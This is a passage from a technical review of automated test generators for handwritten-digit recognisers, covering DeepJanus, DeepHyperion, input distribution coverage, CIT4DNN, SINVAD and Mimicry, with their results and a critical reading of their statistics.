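| DeepJanus, inner radius | 10.575 | 10.284 |
| DeepJanus, outer radius | 10.597 | 10.328 |
| DLFuzz, radius of failing images | 9.889 | 9.976 |
| Frontier images in which people saw the seed's digit | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Average confidence when they saw it | 0.46 | 1.52 |

The differences in outer radius (p = 0.0006) and in the number of images that people recognised (p = 0.014) were statistically significant. The DLFuzz images showed no significant difference between the networks, and their average radius was slightly larger for the weaker network.

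In a second survey, two people compared each pair of frontier images, one from each network, and chose the one that was easier to recognise. Both chose the weaker network's image in 77 cases and the stronger network's in 4, and they disagreed in 19. Riccio and Tonella summarise this as 95%, which leaves out the disagreements. The counts add up to 100, although ten surveys with nine comparisons each should give 90. The other ten may be attention checks with an obvious answer. Even if both people chose the weaker network's image in all ten, removing them would still leave 67 to 4.

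### What the radius measures

The outer radii of 10.597 and 10.328 differ by only 2.6%. The difference between these two trained networks is still statistically clear because the ten runs on each gave similar results, with standard deviations of 0.188 and 0.078.

The percentage may understate how much more change the stronger network tolerated. Ordinary handwritten 5s are already far from the typeface 5, so much of the radius comes from the seeds. DLFuzz makes only small changes, so its radius of about 9.9 is probably close to that of the seeds. From that baseline, DeepJanus moved outwards by about 0.7 on the stronger network, twice the 0.35 on the weaker one. This is a rough estimate, since redrawing a seed with sharp edges also changes its distance from the typeface digit.

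The distance from each frontier image to its own seed would measure tolerance more directly, because a digit can change a great deal without getting further from the typeface 5, and some changes bring it closer. The nearly equal inner and outer radii also do not show that the two members of each pair are nearly identical, since two images can be equally far from a reference in different directions.

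The experiment also compared networks that were easy to tell apart, since the weaker one misclassified about one test image in six. Developers are more likely to be choosing between networks with similar accuracy, such as 99.1% and 99.3%, and the experiment doesn't show that the radius could separate those. The radius had a standard deviation of 0.188 between runs, so a much smaller difference would be hard to detect.

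Riccio and Tonella also applied DeepJanus to a simulated car that steers by camera. The search changed the shape of the road, and a failure meant that the car left its lane. They counted a road as valid if its curves met American highway guidelines, which recommend a radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. Only 1 of the 142 failing roads for the well-trained car was valid, compared with 56 of 229 for a car trained on a single winding road. Yet the outer frontier radii of the two cars did not differ significantly at the 5% level (p = 0.09). The outer frontier radius can therefore miss a large difference in quality that is clear from inspecting the failing inputs.

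### How close the frontier comes to human judgement

The recognition survey is more informative than the radius. Riccio and Tonella argue that a good recogniser's frontier should lie outside the set of valid inputs, so that it fails only where people would struggle too. The stronger network does not meet this standard. It misclassified all of its frontier images, but people saw the seed's digit in 77% of them. Its boundary between digits therefore differs from the human one, despite its accuracy of 99.11%.

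The stronger network's boundary seems closer to the human one. People recognised fewer of its frontier images, were less confident about those they recognised, and nearly always found them harder to read in direct comparisons. An average confidence of 0.46 is about halfway between "borderline" and "quite confident", so many of these images are hard cases. A developer deciding what to fix might reasonably put a clear 5 that the network misreads ahead of a barely legible one.

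The 77% figure is uncertain for several reasons. Only one person judged each image, so we can't tell how many of the 69 recognised digits someone else would have read differently. The crowdworkers had to choose a digit even if they saw none, so some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 68% to 86%.

The survey also defined validity differently from Riccio and Tonella's later work. It counted an image as invalid whenever the person named a digit other than the seed's, even if the image was a clear 6. The 21 images that failed this test for the stronger network could therefore include readable digits of the wrong class as well as shapes that resemble no digit. People's average confidence in them was −0.1, almost exactly borderline, which suggests a mixture or a large number of ambiguous shapes. In their 2022 comparison of generators, Riccio and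 Tonella used two assessors per image and offered a "not a digit" option, and people saw the expected digit in 93% of DeepJanus's valid MNIST images. That study tested a different network and used only 5s, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

The share of legible images also depends on the search settings. The first fitness function rewards pairs for being unlike those in the archive, and over 4,000 generations this can push digits towards strange shapes. A shorter run or a larger *k* might leave more of them legible. The comparison between the two networks is fair because they had the same settings, but the 77% for the stronger network could change under different ones.

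### What the curves leave out

The outline shows only where the ink ends, with no grey levels inside a stroke, so DeepJanus cannot make a digit that fades where the pen ran dry or is blurred by a poor scan. It also cannot add smudges or specks, because the background stays black. Pixel-based tools can test such effects, at least crudely.

DeepJanus also has difficulty producing some common differences in handwriting. Its mutations move existing points but never add or remove an outline, so it has no simple way to add a separate mark or draw a bar across the stem of a 7. It can, however, close a gap by pushing two parts of an outline together. In one of Riccio and Tonella's examples, the upper part of a 5 forms a circle, and the digit could pass for a 9. Slanting a 5 or thickening all its strokes is slow because almost every point has to move in a coordinated way, and DeepJanus moves one point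 at a time without rewarding such coordination. Seeds with varied slants and thicknesses can partly make up for this.

Outlines work for MNIST because its digits are light shapes on a plain dark background. In the 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella used the same curves for colour photographs of house numbers. The resulting black-and-white images kept the contours but lost the textures. People judged 61% of them valid, and saw the expected digit in only 9% of the valid ones. Almost none of the failures that DeepJanus reported for house numbers could therefore be used to test whether the recogniser could read the original digit.

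They found no workable curve model for general photographs, which are harder still. A dog's outline leaves out the fur, shading and background that a recogniser of photographs may rely on, and moving a point on the outline does not determine what should fill the space this opens up. A three-dimensional model could supply that information, as the driving simulator does for roads, but someone would have to build one for every kind of object. Weißl and colleagues later avoided this work with Mimicry, which uses a generative model instead of a hand-made description.

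## Mapping failures by handwriting traits

DeepJanus returns a set of frontier pairs, but a tester still has to look through them to find what the misread digits have in common. DeepHyperion, which Riccio, Tonella and two colleagues presented in 2021, sorts images by visible traits as it searches. It outputs a feature map, a grid whose axes might be stroke thickness and slant, with one image in each cell the search reached. A tester can then see whether the recogniser fails on thin digits, on slanted ones, or only on digits that are both.

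### One image per cell

DeepHyperion uses the same Bézier outlines as DeepJanus and scores images by the confidence margin. Its search algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Nguyen and colleagues used to store the best fooling image for each of the ten digits. DeepHyperion instead works on one digit at a time and stores the best image for each combination of traits. An MNIST run in *DeepHyperion* works as follows:

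1. Convert 900 randomly chosen test images of a 5 into outlines, and measure their traits and margins.
2. Choose 800 of them as a starting population, favouring images that lie far apart on the map.
3. Put each image in the cell that matches its traits. If two images fall in the same cell, keep the one with the lower margin.
4. Pick a filled cell at random and slightly mutate a copy of its image.
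5. Measure the copy's traits and margin. Store it if its cell is empty or if its margin is lower than that of the image already there.
6. Repeat from step 4 until the time runs out.

MAP-Elites compares an image only with others that have similar traits. Suppose a thin 5 has a margin of 0.40 and a bold 5 has a margin of −0.20. A search that ranked all images together would soon discard the thin one. MAP-Elites keeps both and is equally likely to choose either as a parent. If a mutation makes a copy of the thin 5 slightly bolder, that copy may land in a neighbouring cell. Repeated mutations of this kind gradually spread the search across the map.

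The final map divides the observed range of each trait into up to 25 equal intervals:

cell = ⌊25 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. If the number of light pixels ranges from 0 to 207, an image of a 5 with 96 light pixels gives 25 × 96 / 207 ≈ 11.6, so it goes in cell 11.

### Choosing the axes

Three of the researchers chose the traits by looking at MNIST digits and rating them on scales from −2 to 2. In a pilot with 30 images, two people rated each image. The researchers proposed boldness, smoothness and discontinuity, and added rotation when they met to discuss their ratings. Each of the three then rated another 200 images alone, for a total of 630.

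They designed several candidate measures and, for each trait, looked for the one that correlated best with the ratings:

| Trait | Best measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness | Luminosity: the number of pixels brighter than 127 | 0.67 |
| Discontinuity | Moves: the total distance between consecutive separate sections of the digit | 0.90 |
| Rotation | Orientation: the slope of a straight line fitted to all non-black pixels | 0.43 |
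| Smoothness | Average angle of the Bézier curves | 0.05 |

The maps leave out smoothness because its correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.241). People also found it hard to judge. In the pilot, the two ratings for smoothness were within one point of each other for only 66% of images, compared with 100% for boldness and discontinuity. The maps therefore cannot show whether the recogniser has trouble with sharp corners.

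The three remaining measures are imperfect too. Luminosity counts all the light pixels, so a large digit scores higher than a small one with equally thick strokes. A fitted line measures slant only roughly when a digit is round or wide, which may explain the modest correlation for orientation. The 630 images were also chosen at random from MNIST, while the main experiment used only 5s, for which the correlations could differ.

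### The comparison with DeepJanus and DLFuzz

The researchers ran DeepHyperion with each pair of traits and compared it with DeepJanus and DLFuzz. Each tool had 30 runs of one hour. The average number of failures per run was:

| Tool | Failures per run |
|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, rotation and boldness | 7,292 ± 184 |
| DeepHyperion, discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 ± 441 |
| DeepHyperion, rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 ± 326 |
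| DLFuzz | 111 ± 7 |
| DeepJanus | 43 ± 4 |

They also placed every tool's images on the same maps and counted the cells that contained a failure. DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells on each map. On the map of rotation and boldness, it had over 250 more such cells than the next best tool. When all filled cells are counted, including those without failures, it covered up to eight times as much of a map as the other tools.

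Sparseness measures how widely the failures are spread. It is the average distance from each failing cell to the farthest other failing cell, counted in steps along the axes. With failures in cells (2, 3), (5, 3) and (5, 9), the farthest distances are 9, 6 and 9, so the sparseness is 8. DeepHyperion's failures were significantly sparser than those of both other tools on all three maps, although its lead over DLFuzz was small for discontinuity and boldness.

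Sparseness is hard to interpret without the number of failing cells. On a 25-by-25 map, two failures in opposite corners have a sparseness of 48, while failures in all 625 cells have a sparseness of about 36.

*DeepHyperion* gives an accuracy of 99.8% for the tested network, which is the default MNIST example from the deep-learning library Keras, trained with the example's own settings. Riccio and Tonella reported 99.11% for the same settings in their DeepJanus experiment. On 10,000 test images, those accuracies correspond to 20 and 89 errors, and 20 would be very few for such a small network. The higher figure may be a mistake, but a mistake would not affect the comparison, because all three tools tested the same network.

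More seriously, the comparison measures success on the map that DeepHyperion is designed to fill. DeepJanus searches for a limited number of distinct frontier pairs, and its archive filters out near-duplicates. Its 43 failures remain after this filtering, so they are not comparable with a count that includes many similar images. The final map has at most 625 cells, so most of the 7,292 failures must share a cell with others.

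The choice of axes also changed DeepHyperion's failure count by a factor of six, with the same network, kind of seed and running time. A raw failure count therefore depends partly on which traits the tester chose to vary.

### Choosing parents that open new cells

Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, addressed part of this problem and also improved the search. Their new version, DeepHyperion-CS, favours parents whose earlier mutations were useful. The contribution score of image *x* is

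CS(*x*) = (number of its mutated copies stored on the map) / (number of times the search has selected it)

An image that the search has not yet selected has a score of 1. If its first copy fills an empty cell or replaces the image already in its cell, the score stays at 1. If the second copy does neither, the score drops to 0.5. DeepHyperion-CS chooses about half of its parents by their rank on this score and the rest at random. With the settings used, the ranking makes the top-ranked image only about 1.5 times as likely to be a parent as the middle-ranked one.

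DeepHyperion-CS also treats all margins below −0.1 as equal. Without this limit, the search could spend time replacing one failure with a slightly more extreme one in the same cell.

In 30 one-hour runs, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in more than 200 cells for each pair of traits, significantly more than the original DeepHyperion. It gained the most for rotation and discontinuity, where it found over 120 more failing cells and filled almost twice as many cells. Much of the gain on the maps with rotation came from strongly left-leaning digits, a region the original left mostly empty. For discontinuity and boldness, the two versions performed similarly for most of the hour.

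Zohdinasab and colleagues also made the comparison with DeepJanus fairer by counting every image it generated during a run, including those it later discarded. This raised DeepJanus's number of failing cells, but both versions of DeepHyperion still had significantly more on all three MNIST maps. DeepHyperion-CS filled up to three times as many cells as DeepJanus. On a simulated driving task, DeepJanus matched DeepHyperion-CS in failing cells on two of three maps once its discarded inputs were counted.

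The filtering explains only part of DeepHyperion's advantage on MNIST. The rest doesn't show that DeepHyperion finds more faults, because the comparison is still based on the cells of its own map.

### Which 5s fail

The maps can also show which traits tend to go with failure. For each cell, *DeepHyperion* reports the share of all images generated there that the recogniser misread. A cell may contain only a few images, so the researchers also calculated a Wilson confidence interval. For a failure share *p* among *n* images, its lower end is

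[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. They marked a cell as highly likely to cause failure if the share was above 0.8 and the lower end was above 0.65. Nine failures out of ten images give a lower end of about 0.60, which is not enough. Eighteen out of twenty give 0.70, so that cell qualifies even though the share is the same.

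Thin, left-leaning 5s were very likely to fail, as were thin 5s made of disconnected pieces. Bold 5s caused failures when part of the digit closed into a circle, which made them look like 6s or 9s. The maps from DeepHyperion-CS also had a clear region of failures among thick, continuous digits.

Some of these images may no longer show a readable 5. The original DeepHyperion only required the mutated points to stay inside the 28-by-28 grid and the new image to differ from its parent. DeepHyperion-CS also required each image to stay within a Euclidean distance of 2 of its seed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a fairly strict limit, since the closest 4 and 9 in MNIST are 2.83 apart. Neither study had people check which digit the failing images showed.

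The failure shares also describe only the images that the search made, not handwritten digits in general. A mutated copy of a misread 5 is likely to be misread too, and the search retains misread images as parents. Because the images in a cell are related, the Wilson interval, which assumes independent cases, is probably too narrow. A share of 0.9 for thin, left-leaning 5s does not mean that the recogniser would misread 90% of such digits on real forms, and a developer would need to collect real examples to find that rate. The developer can use the map to choose which examples to collect, and can use DeepAtash, a later tool, to generate more images for a chosen region.

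### Coverage over learned traits

People have to name, rate and measure the axes of a DeepHyperion map, and they may overlook traits that matter. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) avoids this work by taking the axes from a variational autoencoder, a generative model with an encoder that compresses an image into a short latent vector and a decoder that turns the vector back into an image. One number in the vector might control slant, and another a mixture of traits with no everyday name.

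Input distribution coverage (IDC) measures how much of this latent space an existing test set covers:

1. A validator discards images that do not resemble the training data.
2. The encoder converts each remaining image into a latent vector. IDC ignores any dimension whose values hardly vary between images.
3. IDC divides every other dimension into intervals of equal probability.
4. It counts the combinations of intervals that appear in the test set.

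Training pushes the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so IDC can calculate the intervals in advance. To make four intervals, it cuts each dimension at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, so each should contain about a quarter of the images.

Covering every combination of all the dimensions is impractical. Nine dimensions with 20 intervals each have 20⁹, or about 500 billion, combinations. IDC therefore considers only *t* dimensions at a time. For *k* dimensions and *p* intervals, the number of *t*-way combinations is

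C(*k*, *t*) × *p*ᵗ

where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* dimensions out of *k*. Take three dimensions with four intervals each and consider them in pairs. There are 3 × 4² = 48 combinations. An image that falls in intervals 2, 4 and 1 covers three of them: 2 and 4 in the first two dimensions, 2 and 1 in the first and third, and 4 and 1 in the last two. With nine dimensions, 20 intervals and *t* = 3, there are 84 × 8,000 = 672,000 combinations, and each image covers 84.

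IDC can exclude very improbable combinations from the total. In a high-dimensional normal distribution, most vectors lie within a limited range of distances from the centre. The tester chooses what share of the distribution to cover, such as 99.99%, and IDC excludes any combination that cannot occur within the corresponding range.

Unlike neuron coverage, IDC uses a validator. *TEASMA* (2023) notes that IDC counts only images that follow the training distribution, whereas criteria based on a network's internal activity also count other images. A tester therefore cannot raise the IDC score by adding static. The validator was slow, taking about 8,200 seconds for 10,000 MNIST images, while the rest of the calculation took less than half a minute.

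### How much of the latent space MNIST covers

With each latent dimension divided into 20 intervals, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered at most 80% of the three-way combinations for any of the four autoencoders. Each group of three dimensions has 8,000 combinations, and even 10,000 independent draws from a perfect normal distribution would be expected to cover only about 71% of them, because some draws would land in the same combination. The incomplete coverage therefore does not necessarily mean that the test set lacks common styles of handwriting.

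Dola and colleagues chose 20 intervals partly to keep the score from approaching 100%, where it could not distinguish between test generators. Fewer intervals would raise the score for the same images. The score also depends on the autoencoder. The four used for MNIST had between six and nine useful dimensions and gave different coverage for the same images. IDC percentages are therefore comparable only if they use the same latent space and intervals.

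Dola and colleagues used dSprites, a synthetic set of simple shapes with known size, position and rotation, to check whether coverage reflects variety. In 585 of 750 comparisons, adding images with a new trait value raised coverage more than adding about nine times as many images with familiar values. The result did not hold for rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. This is fairly good evidence that IDC responds to variety rather than just to the number of images.

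The evidence that test sets with higher coverage find more errors is much weaker. For MNIST, Dola and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misread images. But they built each test set by adding images to the previous one, so neither could fall. The number of images would have correlated with the errors just as well. A better test would compare sets of the same size with different coverage.

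### CIT4DNN: tests for every three-way combination

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to generate new images. It first builds a covering array, a table in which each row gives one interval for every latent dimension. Every combination of intervals for any three dimensions appears in at least one row. For each row, the tool picks a latent vector that falls within the intervals, and the decoder turns it into an image.

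For MNIST, with nine latent dimensions divided into 20 intervals each, CIT4DNN covered every three-way combination in the central 99% of the latent distribution with 14,658 images. Any such set needs at least 8,000 images, since each image covers only one of the 8,000 combinations for a given group of three dimensions. CIT4DNN took 15 seconds, while random sampling needed about 99,000 images and 137 seconds.

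CIT4DNN's advantage over random sampling was greater for rare digits. Dola and colleagues also targeted the part of the distribution between 99.99% and 99.9999%, which should contain about one image in 10,000. CIT4DNN covered all the three-way combinations in that region in 74 seconds, while random sampling drew 1.5 billion vectors in an hour and covered 88% of them.

Like DeepXplore, CIT4DNN records a failure when recognisers disagree. On MNIST, it compared two networks, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, which had test accuracies of 99.05% and 98.53%.

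| Part of the latent distribution | Images | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central 99% | 14,658 | 768 | 5.2% |
| 99% to 99.99% | 15,825 | 1,792 | 11.3% |
| 99.99% to 99.9999% | 16,073 | 3,145 | 19.6% |

The networks' error rates add up to 2.42%, so they could disagree on at most 2.42% of the MNIST test images. Even in the central region, CIT4DNN found disagreements at more than twice that rate.

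The increase among rare images is harder to interpret because a disagreement proves an error only if the image shows a clear digit, and images from the edge of the latent distribution are more likely to be ambiguous. Dola and colleagues looked at samples of the generated images and compared them with the original data using automatic measures of realism, but their formal realism experiment covered only the central 99%. They expect images from too far out not to resemble the training data. As with DeepXplore, the count also misses any error the networks share.

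One study compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS on DeepHyperion's own maps of boldness, discontinuity and rotation. CIT4DNN ran for less than two minutes and DeepHyperion-CS for an hour. Across ten repetitions, CIT4DNN's combined set of common and rare images filled significantly more cells and was more widely spread than DeepHyperion-CS's images. This is a strong result for variety, because CIT4DNN did not use these traits to guide its search. However, DeepHyperion-CS divided its hour among all ten digits, and the comparison counted filled cells rather than failures.

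CIT4DNN was also compared with SINVAD, which searches a latent space for failures directly. On common MNIST images, SINVAD found 842 disagreements in five hours, while one pass of CIT4DNN found 671. CIT4DNN can make a second test set with little computation by swapping the columns of its covering array, which preserves full coverage. The two sets together took 50 seconds and produced 1,339 disagreements. A tester who wants many varied failures may therefore do better to cover the latent space systematically than to search for each failure in turn.

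### What a filled map leaves untested

A filled cell means that the search made at least one image with those traits. Even if the recogniser read that image correctly, it may fail on others in the same cell, because they can differ in any trait the map leaves out. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion-CS's failures with the training data on the map of discontinuity and boldness. On average, 61 failing cells contained training images, all of which the recogniser had read correctly, and another 101 contained none. At the map's resolution, boldness and discontinuity alone cannot explain the failures in the 61 cells.

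An empty cell is also ambiguous. Its combination of traits may be impossible, such as almost no ink and a very large total distance between the digit's pieces. Or it may be possible but hard to reach by small mutations, like the strongly left-leaning 5s that the original DeepHyperion mostly missed.

Full three-way coverage of a latent space also leaves most of it untested. The 14,658 images from CIT4DNN include at most one in 35 million of the possible nine-way combinations. If a recogniser fails only when four traits occur together, a test set that covers every three-way combination may still miss the failure.

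The latent space also depends on the autoencoder's training data. If the training images include very few 7s with a bar across the stem, the autoencoder may not learn to represent the bar, and the validator may discard crossed 7s as too unlike the training data. IDC could then reach 100% for a test set with no crossed 7s, even if many people write the digit that way.

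## Searching with generative models

CIT4DNN covers a latent space evenly and doesn't use the recogniser's output to decide where to look next. Other test generators search the latent space for failures. Each candidate is a vector of numbers, and a mutation changes some of them. A generative model turns the new vector into an image, and the recogniser's output for that image determines the candidate's fitness.

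### From a vector to a digit

Like CIT4DNN, several of these generators use a variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder maps each image to a small range of latent vectors, and the decoder learns to rebuild the image from vectors drawn from that range. Training also keeps these ranges close to a standard normal distribution, so most vectors drawn from that distribution decode to something like a digit, even if they match no training image.

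*Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) that reduces each MNIST image to two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. Images of the same digit form clusters, but the 4s and 9s overlap. The VAE may decode a point from the overlap into a shape that looks like both digits.

Latent vectors also capture differences between image sets that neuron coverage misses. In *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) divided the range of each of eight latent variables into three sections, giving 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Sets with images of only one digit covered between 14% and 30% of the combinations, and a set with all ten digits covered 84%. Neuron coverage was about 73% for every set.

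The advantage over pixels is easiest to see halfway between two images. Averaging the pixels of a 4 and a 7 gives a double exposure with two faint digits on top of each other. A VAE can average their latent vectors instead and decode the result:

*x*ₜ = D((1 − *t*) E(*x*₀) + *t* E(*x*₁))

Here E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and *t* runs from 0 (the first image) to 1 (the second). The images in between usually show a single shape that changes gradually from one digit into the other.

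A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks together. The generator turns random vectors into images, while the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. A standard GAN has no encoder, so a search usually starts from a random vector instead of a chosen MNIST image. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. A search can mutate the starting noise or adjust the denoising steps.

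### SINVAD: evolving latent vectors

*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) presents a generator that searches the latent space of a VAE. For MNIST, each latent vector has 400 numbers, about half the number of pixels in an image.

The first experiment looked for images with a chosen level of surprise. If LSA(*x*) is the likelihood-based surprise of image *x* and *s* is the target, the search minimises

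f(*x*) = |LSA(*x*) − *s*|

The algorithm adds random noise to one latent number at a time and keeps the change if f falls. Kang and colleagues ran the same procedure on pixels for comparison. In their example, the two searches produced images with the same fitness, but the pixel search's image looked like static and the latent search's looked like a digit.

To find failures near a seed *x*₀, SINVAD uses a genetic algorithm with a different fitness function:

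f(*x*) = ∞ if the recogniser gives *x* the same label as *x*₀, and |E(*x*) − E(*x*₀)| otherwise

The search therefore looks for the misclassified image whose latent vector is closest to the seed's. The function does not include the confidence margin, so a search that began very close to the seed would start on a plateau.

SINVAD avoids the plateau by starting far from the seed. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to all 400 numbers, which moves the vector about √400 = 20 units. Some of these scattered vectors are likely to decode to images with a different label, and the search then works back towards the seed. In the pseudo-code that Kang and colleagues published for the extended version, the steps are as follows:

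1. Encode a test image, such as a 4, and create a population by adding noise to its latent vector.
2. Decode every vector and calculate its fitness.
3. Keep the ten best vectors and combine random pairs of them to make children.
4. Add noise to the numbers in each child that differ from the seed's.
5. Reset a random selection of the child's numbers to the seed's values.
6. Repeat from step 2, making the mutations 30% smaller whenever the best fitness has stopped improving.

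The resets in step 5 remove changes that the failure doesn't need. Suppose a seed has the latent vector (0.5, −1.0, 0.2), and the recogniser reads the image from (1.7, −1.0, 1.8) as a 9. The distance is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0. If a child resets the last number to 0.2 and the recogniser still reads a 9, the distance drops to 1.2. (This assumes that encoding the decoded image gives back the same vector, which is only approximately true in practice.)

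The resulting images are close to the recogniser's decision boundary, where its two highest scores are equal. Across 10,000 of them, the average gap between those scores was 0.06, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test images. In the earlier version, Kang and colleagues also switched off random neurons and found that predictions varied more than five times as much for SINVAD's images as for test images. Neither result is surprising, since almost any search for nearby failures would find images that the recogniser classifies less confidently than a set of mostly easy digits.

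### Do people find the images ambiguous too?

A search over pixels can often bring an image to a recogniser's decision boundary without changing which digit people see. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, reasoned that a search restricted to realistic digits has fewer ways to do this and can reach the boundary only by making the digit itself ambiguous. If so, people should also find SINVAD's boundary images confusing.

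They took 100 MNIST seeds and made three boundary images from each, one with SINVAD and two with standard gradient attacks. About 300 participants rated how much each image resembled the two digits on either side of the boundary, on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score is

confusion = 5 − |rating for one digit − rating for the other|

A clear 7 might get 5 for "7" and 1 for "9", which gives a confusion score of 1. An image with 3 for both would score 5.

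SINVAD's image was the most confusing of the four, which included the unaltered seed, in 55% of cases. Its advantage over the next most confusing method was statistically significant but small to medium. People also took slightly longer over SINVAD's images, averaging 7.2 seconds compared with 6.1 for real digits.

The confusion score alone can't distinguish an ambiguous digit from a meaningless shape, because an image rated 1 for both digits would also score 5. Kang and colleagues therefore added the two ratings. The average total was 6.12 for SINVAD and 6.24 for real digits, and the difference was not significant. This rules out a large share of images that resemble neither digit, but it doesn't show that SINVAD's images look as much like handwriting as real ones. A clear 7 with ratings of 5 and 1 has the same total as an odd shape rated 3 for both digits.

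The study supports the idea that a latent search changes the digit itself as well as the recogniser's output. This is a drawback for a tester who wants clear errors, because if people can't tell whether an image shows a 7 or a 9, the recogniser's uncertainty about it isn't an error.

### Finding pairs of digits that a recogniser confuses

SINVAD can also show which digits a recogniser tends to confuse. To do this, it sets the fitness to infinity unless the recogniser gives the image a chosen label, such as 9. Many of these searches fail. The share that succeed, called the class escape rate, tends to be higher for pairs of digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9.

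Kang and colleagues tested whether the escape rate could reveal faulty training data. They chose three pairs of digits that their recogniser rarely confused (0 and 1, 2 and 5, and 6 and 7), mixed up a proportion of the labels within each pair, and trained a new network for each proportion. When 10% or less of the labels were mixed up, the proportion had a correlation of 0.88 with the rise in the escape rate and 0.53 with the error rate on the MNIST test images. At 20% or more, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.98 for the escape rate and 0.95 for the test error rate.

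This use of ambiguous images is more practical because it depends on how easily the search crosses a boundary, not on whether every image has a trustworthy label. However, the researchers measured the rise in escape rate relative to a network trained on clean labels, and they knew which pairs of digits to check. A tester with a single suspect network would have neither advantage and would have to work out whether a high escape rate came from faulty labels or from the similarity of the two digits.

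### Fixing the label in advance

SINVAD uses the seed's label as the expected label. Byun and colleagues instead use a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder receive the digit as an extra input. With the label fixed at 5, different latent vectors should produce 5s in different handwriting. The test fails if the recogniser classifies any of these images as another digit.

The generator also has a second VAE, which learns the distribution of the first one's latent vectors. Encoded images never follow a standard normal distribution exactly, so a random vector may fall in a region where the decoder was trained on few examples. The second VAE corrects for this by turning a random vector of 32 numbers into one that resembles an encoded image.

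The search looks for images about which the recogniser is uncertain. It estimates this uncertainty, σ, by running the recogniser repeatedly with different neurons switched off and measuring how much the predictions vary. To keep the digits plausible, it also rewards latent vectors near the centre of the distribution. For a vector *u*, the combined objective is

objective(*u*) = *w*₁ × (e^σ − 1) / (e^σ + 1) + *w*₂ × Σ e^(−*uᵢ*²)

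The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ balance uncertainty against plausibility. The uncertainty term rises from 0 towards 1 as σ increases, and equals 0.46 when σ is 1. In the plausibility term, a latent number contributes 1 if it is 0, 0.37 if it is 1, and 0.0001 if it is 3. The search uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of vectors through the latent space and steers each one partly towards the best vector the group has found.

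Byun and colleagues compared this search with drawing latent vectors at random. Each method ran until it had produced 1,000 images on which a recogniser with 99.15% accuracy failed. A person then judged whether each image was a realistic example of the intended digit.

| | Search | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,324 | 300,256 |
| Running time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s |
| Failing images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
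| Accepted by a person | 310 | 663 |

Random sampling did better than the search on both time and quality. It needed 90 times as many images, but each took about a thousandth of a second, compared with about a third of a second for the search. Checking took 1.7 seconds per image. With that time included, random sampling produced about 20 accepted failures a minute and the search about 7.

The search probably did poorly mainly because of its fitness function. An image can make a recogniser uncertain because it is an unusual 5 or because it hardly looks like a 5, and the plausibility term evidently didn't keep out the second kind. A search might still be worthwhile for a recogniser that is too slow for 300,000 queries.

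The results also show that fixing the label does not guarantee a recognisable image of that digit. Some of the 337 images rejected from the random sample were too confusing for people, and others showed the wrong digit. However, checking a proposed label is easier than choosing one, so human filtering remains practical at this scale.

### Mimicry: mixing two digits

Mimicry, built by Weißl and colleagues, searches for boundary images by looking for vectors between two particular digits. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN that gives a search more control over what changes. StyleGAN first passes a random vector and a class label through a mapping network, which produces an intermediate vector with several layers. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mainly affect overall shape, the next four affect finer structure and texture, and the last ones affect colour. A search can therefore change an object's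 outline with little change to its surface. This is less useful for grey digits than for photographs, because the digits have no colour and little texture.

For a starting image of a 5, Mimicry works as follows:

1. It generates a 5 from a random vector, and tries again if the recogniser doesn't read it as a 5.
2. It finds the recogniser's second choice for this image, such as 6, and generates a vector for that digit.
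3. It creates a population of random weight lists, with one weight for each layer.
4. It mixes the two vectors according to each list, generates the images and evaluates them.
5. It evolves the weight lists and repeats from step 4.

For a layer with weight κ, the mixture is

*w*′ = κ*w*₀ + (1 − κ)*w*₁

where *w*₀ belongs to the 5 and *w*₁ to the 6. A weight of 1 keeps the layer from the 5, and a weight of 0 takes it from the 6. Choosing the second-ranked digit saves effort because the recogniser already finds some resemblance to it. The second choice can change during the search if another boundary turns out to be closer.

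Step 1 discards any image that the recogniser misreads from the start, because Mimicry's search is meant to approach the boundary from the side where the recogniser is right. Byun and colleagues collect these misread images with random sampling, so a tester using Mimicry might want to save them for checking.

The main objective measures how evenly the recogniser's confidence is balanced. If *p*₁ is the score for the original digit and *p*₂ the score for its rival, Mimicry minimises

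balance = |*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

The balance is the gap between the two chosen digits' scores divided by their sum. Scores of 0.60 and 0.30 give 0.33, and scores of 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02. Dividing by the sum keeps the search between the two chosen digits. If a third digit had most of the confidence and their scores were only 0.10 and 0.08, the gap would still be 0.02, but the balance would be 0.11.

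A second objective rewards weight lists that differ from earlier ones. Mimicry optimises both objectives with AGE-MOEA-2, an evolutionary algorithm similar to NSGA-II that also estimates the shape of the Pareto front to decide which solutions to keep.

### Mimicry against SINVAD and DeepJanus

Weißl and colleagues let each tool query the recogniser up to 15,000 times per boundary image and set a target of ten images of each digit. About 20 people then judged ten of the MNIST images from each tool.

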